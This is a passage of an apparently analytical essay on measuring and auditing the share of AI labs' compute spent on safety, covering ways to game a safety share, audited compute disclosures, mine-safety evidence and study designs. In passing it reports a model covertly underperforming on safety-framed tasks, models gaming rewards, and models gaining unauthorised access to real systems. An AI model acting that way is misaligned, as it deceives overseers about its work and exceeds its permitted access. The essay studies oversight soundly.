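where *r* is how much the worker dislikes risk, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the errors in measuring each task. As σ₂² grows, the bonus for the second task becomes too expensive. If the employer can't do without that task, it has to drop the first bonus too. The best contract may then be a fixed salary, even when the employer can measure the first task perfectly.

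A lab's safety share measures how much of its compute is used for work labelled as safety. It doesn't measure other parts of safety work, such as choosing good research questions, assigning the best staff to them, and delaying a launch after a bad test result. If a lab is judged on its share, these compete with the share for managers' attention, and a delayed launch can cost far more than the compute for the test. A lab could therefore become less careful while meeting a 10% target.

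This conclusion depends on the two tasks competing. If safety researchers have good ideas but too few chips, more compute makes the rest of their work more productive, and a compute target helps with both. By Leike's account, Superalignment was in that position. A target is more likely to do harm once a safety group has all the chips it can use well.

Holmström and Milgrom also showed that it can help to give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A lab could make its finance staff responsible for meeting the share, and judge its head of safety on the quality of the research.

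### Three ways to turn 6% into 10%

Suppose a lab uses 100 units of research compute, including 6 for safety, and has promised to reach 10%. It could get there without doing any more safety work:

| Method | What the lab does | Safety compute counted | Research compute counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 6 | 100 | 6% |
| Relabelling | Counts 4 units of interpretability work that mainly improves its models | 10 | 100 | 10% |
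| Changing the denominator | Records 40 units of data generation as product development | 6 | 60 | 10% |
| Buying compute elsewhere | Has a partner do 40 units of training on chips outside the lab's records | 6 | 60 | 10% |

The lab does the same work in every row. Relabelling needs the smallest change, only 4 units, while each of the other two methods has to remove 40 units from the total.

Some of these changes can be honest. Anthropic's 6% leaves out work that advances both safety and capability, and a later estimate could reasonably include part of that work. A lab that changes its definition could publish the share under both definitions for a year, so readers can see how much of the rise comes from the change.

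Tax records provide better evidence on relabelling than AI labs do. The US government gives companies a tax credit for qualifying research, so they have a reason to describe other spending as research. Laplante, Skaife and colleagues (2019), in *Limits of Tax Regulation*, found evidence that companies do this. The definition of qualifying research leaves room for judgement, as any definition of safety work would.

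A Chinese policy is closer to a minimum share, because companies qualified for a much lower tax rate only if their research spending exceeded a set percentage of sales. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that reported research spending rose significantly, but that part of the increase came from relabelling other expenses. The paper estimated that relabelled expenses made up about a quarter of reported research spending.

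So the policy also produced real research. If a lab reported a 10% safety share and a quarter of that was relabelled work, the genuine share would be 7.5%, still higher than the original 6%. The relabelled share could easily be larger at an AI lab, because tax authorities can inspect a company's records and fine it, while a lab that makes a voluntary promise usually checks its own figures.

### Dean and Larsen's audited disclosures

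In November 2026, Dean and Larsen published a four-step scheme called verified compute allocation disclosures, which would make such tricks harder.

The lab logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and who ran the job. For research, the entry also includes the code, the datasets and links to any jobs or AI agents that the job started. If an agent launched the job, the entry names that agent. For customers' requests, the log records the model, the amount of text processed and whether the lab will use the exchange for training. It also keeps the text of each exchange unless the customer's contract forbids it. Entries for monitoring jobs link to the work they monitor.

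Next, the lab converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as Nvidia H100 hours. Otherwise, a lab could give its safety group a tenth of all chip-hours, all on old hardware, and claim credit for a tenth of its compute. OpenAI reportedly gave its Superalignment team old hardware in this way, though the team's share was much smaller. AI systems and people then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, counting any work with a capabilities benefit as capabilities. The lab also estimates how much of its compute is idle because of breakdowns, spare capacity or new equipment that it hasn't started to use.

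In the third step, the lab publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, conversion ratios, estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

That sample could be a good way to expose relabelling. If 5% of the compute in the category is actually capabilities work, the chance that at least one capabilities project appears among the 30 is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. In the relabelling example above, 4 of the 10 units are mislabelled, so about 12 of the 30 descriptions would be of mislabelled work. Readers would still have to recognise that work from descriptions the lab wrote.

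Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. The auditors that six companies have agreed to hire under a White House accord might suit this job. Dean and Larsen want labs to first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. Labs would then move the disclosures to financial reports or another channel where a false statement has serious legal consequences.

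Dean and Larsen list seven attacks on their own system. They single out using external compute and misclassifying capabilities work, which a lab could do without an outright lie, and recommend that each report explicitly deny both. They also warn that executives may deceive the auditor, staff may conspire without their leaders' knowledge, and people may adapt their work to suit the measure.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that unlogged compute is a problem for almost any limit on AI development. For example, a lab might promise to wait some months before its own researchers use a new model. Although this sounds like a rule about dates, not compute, the lab could break it by running the model on chips that nobody monitors.

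Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their scheme is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a limit would give labs strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under that pressure. They say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal, and no lab has tested the estimate.

An error of that size matters much more for small categories than for large ones. In their example of a slowdown, the capabilities share falls from 66% of compute to 20%. If the 6% means percentage points of all compute, the true figure might be 26%, still a large cut. But research outside the capabilities category takes only 4% of compute before the slowdown, so a six-point error could exceed the whole category. The scheme could then verify a cap on capabilities research but could not distinguish a lab that uses 4% of its compute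 for safety from one that uses almost none. If the 6% is instead relative to each figure, the 4% would be accurate to within a quarter of a point.

### Whether more spending means more safety work

Suppose a lab raises safety's share of its compute from 6% to 10%, and an auditor confirms that the increase is real. In Gan's model, about half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute. If the other half grows with the square root of safety compute, raising the share by two-thirds increases that half by 29% and safety learning as a whole by only about 15%.

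Superalignment's record fits the idea that some safety research needs few chips. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, despite the shortage. But a person familiar with its work told Kahn that the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas, so actually receiving the 20% would probably have helped.

A deadline can make extra spending less useful. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, studied US federal agencies, which often lose money they have not spent by the end of the year. Spending in the last week was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, and the technology projects agencies bought that week had substantially lower quality ratings. A lab that left most of a four-year pledge until the final year would be in a similar position. It could use up the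 compute by running the same evaluations ten times, since every run would count as safety work.

A fixed share also penalises efficiency. Suppose 4 of the lab's 6 units of safety compute are for evaluations, and an engineer finds a way to run them just as well with half the chips. The share falls from 6% to about 4%. If the lab has good safety uses for the 2 freed units, the commitment keeps them in safety research, which is an advantage. If it doesn't, managers have to waste the compute or explain why they missed the target.

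Equal spending also may not buy equal work because AI systems now do part of the research, and they may get less done on safety tasks. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% in matched tasks framed as capabilities research. At those rates, a lab would need about 60% more compute to do the same work under the safety label, which would raise its safety share without producing any more safety research.

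## Who sees the figures and who can act on them

Even an accurate, audited figure for safety spending changes the budget only if it reaches someone with both the power and a reason to change it. The head of safety at the example lab probably already knows that safety work costs about $300m a year, but can't increase that amount without someone else's agreement. The effect also depends on who reads the figure, since the same $300m might lead a finance chief to propose a cut and a trustee to ask for more.

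### Managers and staff

Product managers see whatever safety costs the lab charges to them. They don't set the central safety group's budget, but they decide how much testing to order beyond the minimum and when to ask for a launch. Being charged for safety work gives them a reason to want less of it. A list of the dangerous flaws in each product might have the opposite effect, because managers wouldn't want to be at the top of it, but it would record harm rather than spending.

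The manager with the busiest product may be the worst person to rely on for safety, since US metal mines became less safe when metal prices rose. In *Employers choose production over safety when business is good, Yale researcher says*, Safety+Health reports that injuries fell at mines that saw no surge in demand but benefited from a surge at a sister mine. At the example lab, a boom in coding-agent sales could pay for more testing of the chat app while the coding-agent manager postponed tests of the coding agent. Someone above the product teams would need to see both products' figures to notice.

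The finance chief sees the safety line every month and can take a proposed cut straight to the chief executive. When the lab is about to miss a target, the finance chief will usually push safety spending down. Most finance executives in the surveys of earnings targets said they would cut discretionary costs in that situation. In an ordinary quarter, the finance chief may be the first to notice that the safety group has spent only $150m of its $220m budget because its chips went to a training run. But finance staff tend to treat underspending as a saving, and the group gets its chips back only if the report also reaches whoever allocates compute.

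Employees don't vote on the budget, but they can ask about it in front of colleagues, resign or speak publicly. When Jan Leike left OpenAI, he publicly disclosed information about the Superalignment team's compute that the company had not published. Staff who joined a lab because of its safety work will mostly want more of it, although many of them also own stock that gains value when profits rise.

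Anthropic lists three channels on its Transparency Hub for staff to raise safety concerns: an emergency system for incidents, a general forum, and an anonymous channel for violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. A budget cut would violate the policy only if Anthropic had committed to a budget in it.

### Directors, founders and trustees

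A board of directors can usually replace the chief executive, so it has the power to protect a safety budget. But it depends on managers for information. Directors who approve $4bn of research spending as a single item could approve another $4bn next year without learning that spending on safety work within it had halved.

At Anthropic, much of this power will belong to people who gain nothing from a higher margin. Under the terms in Anthropic's share-offering filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Its trustees hold no equity and are independent of the company's managers and investors (Anthropic, 2026). The seven co-founders will hold, through a company they own, a single share with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors. If the board had seven seats, the trust would fill four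 and the founders would decide who filled the other three, even if all the other stockholders voted together against them.

A trustee who saw safety spending fall would have no financial reason to welcome it, but it is less certain that the trustees would act. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The trust would have more control once enough founders had left.

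These voting terms don't require managers to show the board or the trust any figure for safety spending. Both receive a risk report every three to six months. According to Anthropic, it covers the dangers of the company's models, the measures against those dangers, and the decision whether to continue developing and deploying the models. Anthropic could add a page on what the measures cost and how that amount had changed since the last report. A trustee who read that monitoring was adequate but that its budget had fallen by a third could then ask the chief executive about the drop.

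### Mine-safety records in financial reports

The closest evidence on whether the audience matters comes from American mines. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) examines a disclosure rule in the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US financial law. The rule requires mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), mainly publicly traded companies, to include their mines' safety records in their annual and quarterly reports. They must also file a separate notice if inspectors issue an "imminent danger order" for an especially serious breach.

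The Mine Safety and Health Administration, which inspects the mines, already published these records on its website. Christensen and colleagues could therefore estimate the effect of repeating public information where investors would see it, by comparing mines whose owners had to repeat it with mines whose owners did not.

Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* reports that the study covered 151 SEC-registered mine owners. At their mines, safety citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% and injuries fell by 13%, relative to other mines. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that productivity also fell, by 0.9%. In an earlier version of the study, Christensen and colleagues estimated that citations and injuries each fell by about 11%, and called the evidence on productivity only suggestive.

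A 0.9% loss is small for a mine with high profit margins but not for a company with low ones. If the example lab's staff and chips produced 0.9% less at the same cost, it would lose $90m of sales, which would cut its operating profit by 30%.

The mine study isolates the effect of visibility better than most of the other evidence, because the disclosure rule changed who was likely to read the safety record without fining owners for injuries or charging them for risk. Yale's trial combined information about energy use with a charge for it, and the change in British accounting rules altered how much cutting research added to that year's profit.

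Investors responded to the SEC filings. Chicago Booth reports that, after an imminent danger order, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much when the owner had filed a notice with the SEC as when the order appeared only on the inspectors' website. The effect was particularly strong among funds specialising in socially responsible investing. The median share-price reaction to a citation was also 1.4 percentage points worse when the owner had reported it in an SEC filing.

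Executives may have been another new audience. The chief executive and finance chief of an SEC-registered company have to certify its annual report, which after 2010 included the mines' safety records. Some of the improvement could have come from executives reading those records, even if no investor did.

Other explanations are possible. Congress passed the law three months after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 miners. The mine's owner was a listed company, and other listed owners might have become more careful after the disaster even without the law. Counting citations per hour of inspection adjusts for more frequent inspections but not for this extra care. Under-reporting is a less convincing explanation, because injuries, which owners report, and citations, which inspectors issue, fell by similar amounts.

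The rule made mine owners disclose harm and danger, not what they spent on safety. ISHN's *Wall Street reforms will open mining companies' safety records* (2011) lists violations, danger orders and proposed fines among the required items. Nearly every reader agrees that fewer violations are better, but safety spending is harder to interpret. A fall from $300m to $200m could mean that a lab had found a cheaper monitor or stopped looking for dangerous behaviour, and a rise could mean greater care, greater danger or waste.

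The figures also come from different sources. A government inspector decides whether a mine has broken a rule, so the owner can get fewer citations mainly by running a safer mine. A lab calculates its own safety spending and can raise the figure by relabelling other work. The nearest equivalent of the mine rule would require a lab to repeat its serious incidents and failed safety tests in its financial reports. This would be less useful for catastrophes so rare that there is nothing to report for decades. For those, a spending figure might still be the only regular sign of the lab's effort.

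### Investors who see safety as waste

Showing investors the cost of safety work could backfire by making cuts look attractive. If investors value the example lab at 30 times its operating profit, cancelling $100m of safety work would seem to make the lab worth $3bn more. Any investor could make this calculation once the lab publishes a safety line. It is correct only if the work does nothing for the lab, but even an investor who counted the lab's own losses from an incident would probably leave out losses to people outside the lab.

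Evidence from coal mining gives this worry some weight. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2021) used records from 4,257 US mines to study what happened when a mine moved from private ownership to a publicly traded company. Violations linked to unlikely accidents rose by nearly 57%, and deaths rose fourfold relative to the average for the sample. They found no such increase in violations linked to the most likely accidents. Coal output per hour of work rose by 13.2%, which they estimate was worth nearly $3.19m a year in profit to the average mine.

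The entire effect occurred in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry suggest that a private owner can tell when low prices are to blame for a bad year, while scattered shareholders may blame the managers. The managers then try to raise output, and take risks that will probably not cause an accident while they are in charge. A new owner may also bring new managers and methods, so shareholder pressure is not the only possible cause. But safety and productivity at these mines were not already changing before the sale.

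The two mining studies are compatible, because the danger at a mine may increase when a listed company buys it, and disclosure may offset part of that increase. Gilje and Wittry conclude that listed owners seem to accept more safety risk even though they have to disclose more.

Founder or trust control should weaken such pressure at an AI lab. Stockholders who consider safety work wasteful cannot outvote Anthropic's founders or remove the directors whom the trust elects. Like a private mine owner, the founders also know whether a poor quarter was due to expensive short-term compute or to bad management, so they have less need to reassure anyone by making cuts.

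But investors can still sell their shares. A lower share price makes it more expensive for a lab to raise money and reduces the value of the stock it pays its staff. Anthropic has enough cash to ignore a lower share price for longer than most companies could.

Voting control also protects a founder who wants to spend less on safety from investors like the mutual funds that sold shares in dangerous mines. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, yet Reuters reported that the company limited how much revenue its anti-scam team could cost it. In Gilje and Wittry's data, the link between public listing and safety appeared only at mines near the company's headquarters, which they take as a sign that private owners care about the communities they live in. If so, freedom from outside shareholders helps only when the people in control already want to prevent harm.

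### What regulators and the public receive

Late in 2026, labs report on safety through several channels, but none of them plainly requires a figure for safety spending:

| Channel | What it covers | Is a safety-spending figure required? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published framework for managing catastrophic risks | No |
| US accounting rules | Total research expense, and significant expenses that top management regularly sees | Only if safety spending counts as one of those significant expenses |
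| Delaware public benefit law | A periodic statement on how the company has served its public purpose and the people it affects | No |
| White House accord | A safety team, an auditor, internal controls and a board review | No |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Safety practices, incidents and the company's published metrics | No, but Anthropic's metrics include safety's share of research compute |

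A regulator has no stake in a lab's profit margin and would probably use a spending figure to push for more safety spending. It could also do harm by treating the industry average as enough. But SB 53 gives regulators descriptions of safety work instead of budgets. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to comply with the law, describes how the company tests models for threats such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and sabotage, how it protects model weights, and how it responds to incidents. Such a framework shows regulators which tests a lab has promised, but not whether the lab has enough staff and chips to do them well. Dean and Larsen's proposal to add compute shares to these frameworks would provide some of that missing information.

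Regular inspection may work better than any document. Gilje and Wittry found that after the US government closed or moved some mine-inspection offices, listed companies' mines had more safety violations and produced more coal if their inspectors were now much farther away. Privately owned mines showed no such change.

Under US accounting rules, what a lab reports internally can affect what it must publish. A company must publish its total research and development expense, but need not divide it by purpose. A 2023 Financial Accounting Standards Board rule also requires listed companies to publish each segment's significant expenses if they are part of its reported profit and top management regularly receives them. If the example lab's chief executive received a monthly safety figure within a segment's results, its accountants would have to decide whether $300m, about 3% of the lab's costs,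 was significant. Executives could keep the figure from investors by leaving it out of the regular report, but then the chief executive would not see it either. Another rule, which takes effect with annual reports for 2027, will require companies to break down their main expense lines by type, such as staff pay and depreciation, but it won't separate safety researchers' pay from that of people who train models.

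Anthropic's duties as a public benefit corporation are no more specific about money. Delaware law lets the board choose the goals and measures for its periodic statement. The first of the five goals in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", and the company promises a new report every year. Anthropic could include safety spending as a measure, but would be free to drop that measure after a bad year. Willison (2026), a software developer, points out that public benefit corporations also don't have to file the yearly public documents that nonprofits send to the US tax authority.

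Anthropic has been more definite about giving away stock. In October, it committed 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. Safety research stays in the company's own budget with no promised percentage, so the public will be able to hold Anthropic to a number for its donations but not for its safety work. However, donating shares doesn't take chips away from customers or researchers.

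The White House accord may lead to new spending without revealing how much. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes it as "morally binding" and says that federal legislation might follow.

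*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

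A company could meet the first deadline by giving existing staff a new team name. Even a truly new team might not get enough compute, as apparently happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team. The board committees would be well placed to catch this, because they already have to review compliance and directors can demand figures that outsiders cannot. A committee could ask for the team's budget, the chip-hours it requested and the chip-hours it received, but the accord's published deadlines don't require it to.

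Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators comes closest to providing a regular safety figure. Anthropic says the evaluators will monitor the metrics it has published, verify safety practices and report incidents. Mowshowitz expects the company to carry out this part of its proposals whatever its rivals do. The evaluators could report that safety's share of compute had fallen, but they could not order Anthropic to restore it. They might also miss a cut in safety staff if they looked only at compute.

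Members of the public can choose another product or press politicians for stricter laws, and many seem likely to favour more safety work. In a survey that Anthropic published, 44% of Americans ranked putting safety before growth among the actions that would do most to make AI benefit humanity, and 47% chose making AI companies legally liable for harm. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. But few people could judge whether 6% of research compute is a lot, and they would probably compare labs' headline percentages without checking what each lab had counted.

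## Telling an effect of the accounts from an effect of the lab's priorities

People who compare labs' headline percentages may find that labs that report a safety share spend more on safety than labs that don't, even if reporting didn't raise the spending. A lab's executives decide both what it measures and what it funds, and both decisions may depend on how much they already care about safety.

### Labs that already value safety

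Comparing labs that report safety's share of research compute separately with labs that don't creates a selection problem, because labs choose whether to report. In a hypothetical group of ten labs, five have executives who care a great deal about safety and give it 7% of research compute, and four of these labs report the share separately. The other five give safety 4%, and only one of them reports it. The average share is then 6.4% among the labs that report and 4.6% among those that don't, a gap of 1.8 percentage points, even though reporting didn't change any lab's allocation.

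At Anthropic, the same concern about safety could explain both the measurement and the safety work. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* mentions a general belief in its author's social circle that Anthropic devotes more resources than DeepMind or OpenAI to making AI go well. Wheatley reports that Anthropic published its safety share days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on labs to coordinate a slowdown.

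Accounting researchers often face this problem. Gow, Larcker and Reiss (2015), in *Causal Inference in Accounting Research*, reviewed every paper that three leading accounting journals published in 2014. Of the 106 original papers that used observational rather than experimental data, 91 tried to establish cause and effect. One common remedy is to match companies that adopted a practice with similar companies that didn't. Researchers could match AI labs by size, growth and ownership, but not by how much their chief executives privately worry about losing control of a model.

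Even a sound estimate from labs that chose to report might not apply to labs required by law to do so. Sprinkle and Williamson (2007), in *Experimental Research in Managerial Accounting*, warn that an effect found when people select themselves may not hold when they don't. For example, a chief executive who asked for a safety figure may see a low one as a reason to spend more, while one who must publish it by law may see the figure only as a cost to keep down.

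### Labs that start measuring after an incident

An incident can lead a lab both to spend more on safety and to start measuring it. A comparison of spending before and after the first report would then credit the report with an increase that the incident caused. Anthropic's 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate them. Most of these events come from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026):

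| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| February | Undid three days of training after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards |
| April | Froze changes to its training environments for about a month and began a company-wide security effort |
| 13–20 July | Used about 6% of its research compute for safety, by its later estimate |
| 30 July | Reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems |
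| August | Put new monitoring in place while some testing and training was on hold |
| 17 September | Published the 6% estimate |

If Anthropic reports 8% next July, publication may not have caused the rise, because the company was expanding its monitoring before it published. The 6% is also a poor baseline because it comes from a week that followed months of extra work on security and training quality, some of which Anthropic may have counted as safety.

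The security effort included moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic described the move on 31 August, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covered it the next day. A researcher who relied on these publication dates to time the move would wrongly place it after the July incidents.

Timing can also make reporting look harmful. Suppose a lab responds to an incident by moving product engineers to safety work for a few months, which raises its safety share from 5% to 9%, and it starts separate reporting at the peak. When the engineers return to their products, the share falls to 6%, and the new reporting appears to have reduced it by three percentage points. Anthropic's reassignments were also temporary, and by early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

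### A difference-in-differences example

Researchers often deal with events that affect every company by using a difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose lab A starts reporting safety separately and lab B doesn't:

| | Safety share before | Safety share a year later | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A, which starts separate reporting | 5% | 7% | +2 |
| Lab B, which does not | 5% | 6% | +1 |

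The estimated effect of separate reporting is (7 − 5) − (6 − 5) = 1 percentage point. This treats lab B's rise as the rise lab A would have had anyway, perhaps because customers of both labs had begun to ask for safer models.

The estimate is correct only if lab A's share would also have risen by exactly one point without the new report. Researchers call this the parallel-trends assumption. The table would look the same whether the report had no effect, because lab A's chief executive had already approved an increase to 7%, or added two points, because the share would otherwise have stayed at 5%. Gow and colleagues explain that the method gives biased answers when unobserved causes determine who adopts a practice, and that few accounting settings come close to random adoption.

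Figures from earlier years would help somewhat. If the two labs' shares had moved together for five years, the assumption would be more plausible, although a new chief executive could still introduce the report and raise the budget in the same month. But with only two labs, researchers can't tell how much of the result is due to chance. If each lab's share typically moves by about one point a year for unrelated reasons, the difference between the two changes will typically be about 1.4 points, so an estimate of one point would be unremarkable.

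Real labs also grow at different rates. By You's estimate, compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If both labs started with a 5% safety share, their research compute grew at those rates and their safety compute stayed constant, their shares a year later would be 1.25% and 1.67%. With Anthropic as lab A, the method would estimate that reporting had lowered its share by 0.4 percentage points, even if reporting had no effect.

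A shock that affects both labs equally cancels out when the two are compared, but labs may respond differently to the same shock. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training in the summer of 2026 after incidents with their models (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on 21 August (Heath, 2026, *Will Anthropic slow down?*), while Anthropic paused only its riskier training environments. Because a pause raises the safety share even if safety work stays the same, the share would rise more at the lab that paused more.

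Lab B might also react to lab A's report. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as responding in kind to OpenAI, which had published its own record the month before. If half of lab B's one-point rise was a response to lab A's report, lab B would have risen by only half a point on its own, and the true effect on lab A would be 1.5 points rather than one.

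Lab B doesn't report safety separately, so someone would have to work out its share from its job records. Lab A has the figure but also a reason to inflate it once people are watching. The comparison therefore needs a definition of safety work that is as hard to game as the one Westover and Sheffield want for capabilities work. If half a point of lab A's rise came from relabelling, the estimated effect on actual safety work would be only half a point. A researcher could avoid counting relabelled work by setting the definition before lab A starts reporting and applying it to both labs' records.

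### Stronger research designs

The data for such studies is hard to get. Zimmerman's *Conjectures regarding empirical managerial accounting research* (2001) argued that the biggest obstacle to research on management accounting was probably the lack of consistent data on companies' internal practices. No data set then covered budgeting, transfer prices and cost allocation across many companies. Zimmerman also warned that the companies that give researchers access are unlikely to be a random sample, since those with problems may be more willing than successful ones with secrets to protect. Among AI labs, the most willing might instead be those proudest of their safety work.

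#### Introducing the report team by team

A single lab could introduce separate reporting gradually. Suppose it has 24 research teams that each do some safety work. It picks 12 at random and gives their heads and the heads' superiors a monthly safety figure from January, then does the same for the other 12 from July. All the teams have the same chief executive and experience the same incidents. If team heads chose when to start instead, the keenest could go first, and the selection problem would return within the company.

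The lab would have to measure safety work at all 24 teams from the start but not show the figures to the second group until July. Its infrastructure and finance departments hold the records this requires, which are chip-hours, staff time and a description of each project. Dean and Larsen's proposed log, which names the owner of each research job, would supply the chip-hours.

Outsiders would need the lab's permission to use this data, but there is a precedent. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent months inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up its research. METR then published a report, although the full version remains private.

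A study of twenty-four teams could detect only a fairly large effect. If a team's safety spending typically varies by 20% over six months for other reasons, the difference between the groups would have to be about 16% to stand out from chance. Teams also compete for compute. If the teams with reports gained 10 units of compute from the others, the difference between the groups would be 20 units, even though the lab's total safety work had not changed. The study also couldn't show how the chief executive would react to a safety total for the whole company.

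#### Budget experiments with managers

Researchers could test that reaction without access to a lab's records. They could give several hundred finance managers the example lab's accounts and ask them to find $100m of savings. Half, chosen at random, would see safety as a separate $300m line, and the rest would see it only within larger totals. A second experiment could ask research managers to cut their own divisions' budgets, with no separate safety line. Together, the experiments would give rough estimates of how often executives would take money from a separate safety line and how much division heads would take from safety work if it were hidden. Those two numbers determine whether a separate line protects safety work.

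The researchers would hold all the data, but they would have to recruit suitable participants, ideally from AI labs. Sprinkle and Williamson explain that experiments can separate causes that are mixed together in company records. Their review includes studies in which people misrepresented private information for as little as $0.25. Two budgeting experiments they cite found that employees padded their budgets more when they knew much more than their superiors, although other studies found no such pattern when the gap in knowledge was small. A head of safety might know far better than the finance chief what evaluations cost, so a useful variation would let some participants inflate their requests.

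Sprinkle and Williamson acknowledge that critics often see generalising to real organisations as the weak point of experiments. A participant who cuts an imaginary alignment team harms nobody and doesn't have to face its members afterwards. The researchers could make the loss to outsiders more realistic by taking money from a charity whenever a participant's cuts led to a simulated incident.

#### The same shock to labelled and unlabelled work

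Researchers could also look at what a lab cuts when its budget suddenly shrinks. Suppose the cost of compute jumps, and the lab cuts the safety work listed on its own line by 15%, from $200m to $170m, and similar work inside other research budgets by 25%, from $100m to $75m. The separate line may have protected the work listed on it. *Shock-Based Causal Inference in Corporate Finance and Accounting Research* (Atanasov and Black, 2016) discusses research that relies on such shocks.

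The two groups would have to contain similar work. If the labelled group is mostly evaluations that the lab must finish before a release, the lab would probably have kept funding it under any heading. The shock would also have to be unrelated to safety, so a jump in chip prices would be suitable but a rogue-agent incident would not. The finance chief and whoever allocates compute hold the necessary data: project budgets before and after the shock, and the requests they refused.

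Minutes of the budget meetings would help in any of these studies. Gow and colleagues recommend studying how a cause produces its effect, including what people did and believed. If a lab's safety budget rose after the lab introduced a new report, but nobody at the budget meeting had read it, the report probably wasn't the reason.

Regular public disclosures would let outsiders do some of this analysis. Under the audited compute disclosures that Lifland and others propose, six labs reporting every two weeks would produce 156 observations a year. But if all six started on the same day, there would be no comparison group. A regulator could stagger their start dates in random order and have auditors collect data from every lab before the first disclosure.

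### Applying findings from mines, factories and universities

Existing studies come from organisations that differ from AI labs in ways that could make visible accounts more or less effective.

An accounting line that reports safety spending in dollars should have less effect at a growing company. At a mine with steady sales, people can see a shrinking safety budget in the dollar figure. But if the example lab doubled its total spending to $19.4bn while safety spending rose from $300m to $400m, the line would show an increase of a third, even though safety's share had fallen from 3.1% to 2.1%. Reporting the share as well would make that fall visible.

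Fast growth also makes a lab less likely to take money from a visible safety budget line, because there is usually new money for everyone. But that could change quickly. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800bn, compared with $131bn of cash. If revenue stopped growing, the company couldn't easily escape those commitments, so discretionary spending such as alignment research would come under more pressure than at a company with fewer fixed costs.

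Rationed compute should also weaken the effect of reporting safety work in dollars. Yale's building managers could respond to a carbon charge by buying better light bulbs, but a lab executive who wants more safety work may have the money and no spare chips. In Gan's model, the extra compute has to come from customers or capability research. A report in chip-hours should have a stronger effect because it shows executives how much compute they would have to move. It would also show product managers how much compute they could lose, so it could either increase or decrease investment in safety.

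Staff who care about the mission will probably strengthen any upward effect of the accounts on safety investment, provided they see the figure. Lifland and colleagues report that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to support work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. Such employees are more likely than most factory workers to object when a safety share falls. Anthropic's share-offering filing creates a class of employee stock that votes on certain limited matters, so staff there will also have a small formal role. But staff who already push hard for safety might win the same budget without a report, in which case the report would add little.

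Accounts should have less effect on safety investment when harms are rare. A mine owner can compare this year's injuries with last year's, but a lab could double its safety spending and see no catastrophes either before or after. Smaller incidents happen more often, and Anthropic's three in July gave its managers something to learn from. A report that combined spending with such incidents would be closer to what mine owners had to disclose.

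The effect is weaker still when outsiders bear the harm. Accident reports can persuade a factory owner to spend more because the factory pays for some of the accidents, but a lab would pay only part of the cost of a catastrophe. The damage from Yale's carbon emissions also fell mostly on outsiders, but Yale charged its buildings for the emissions. Yale's results are therefore better evidence about charging a lab's teams for risk than about only showing them a figure.
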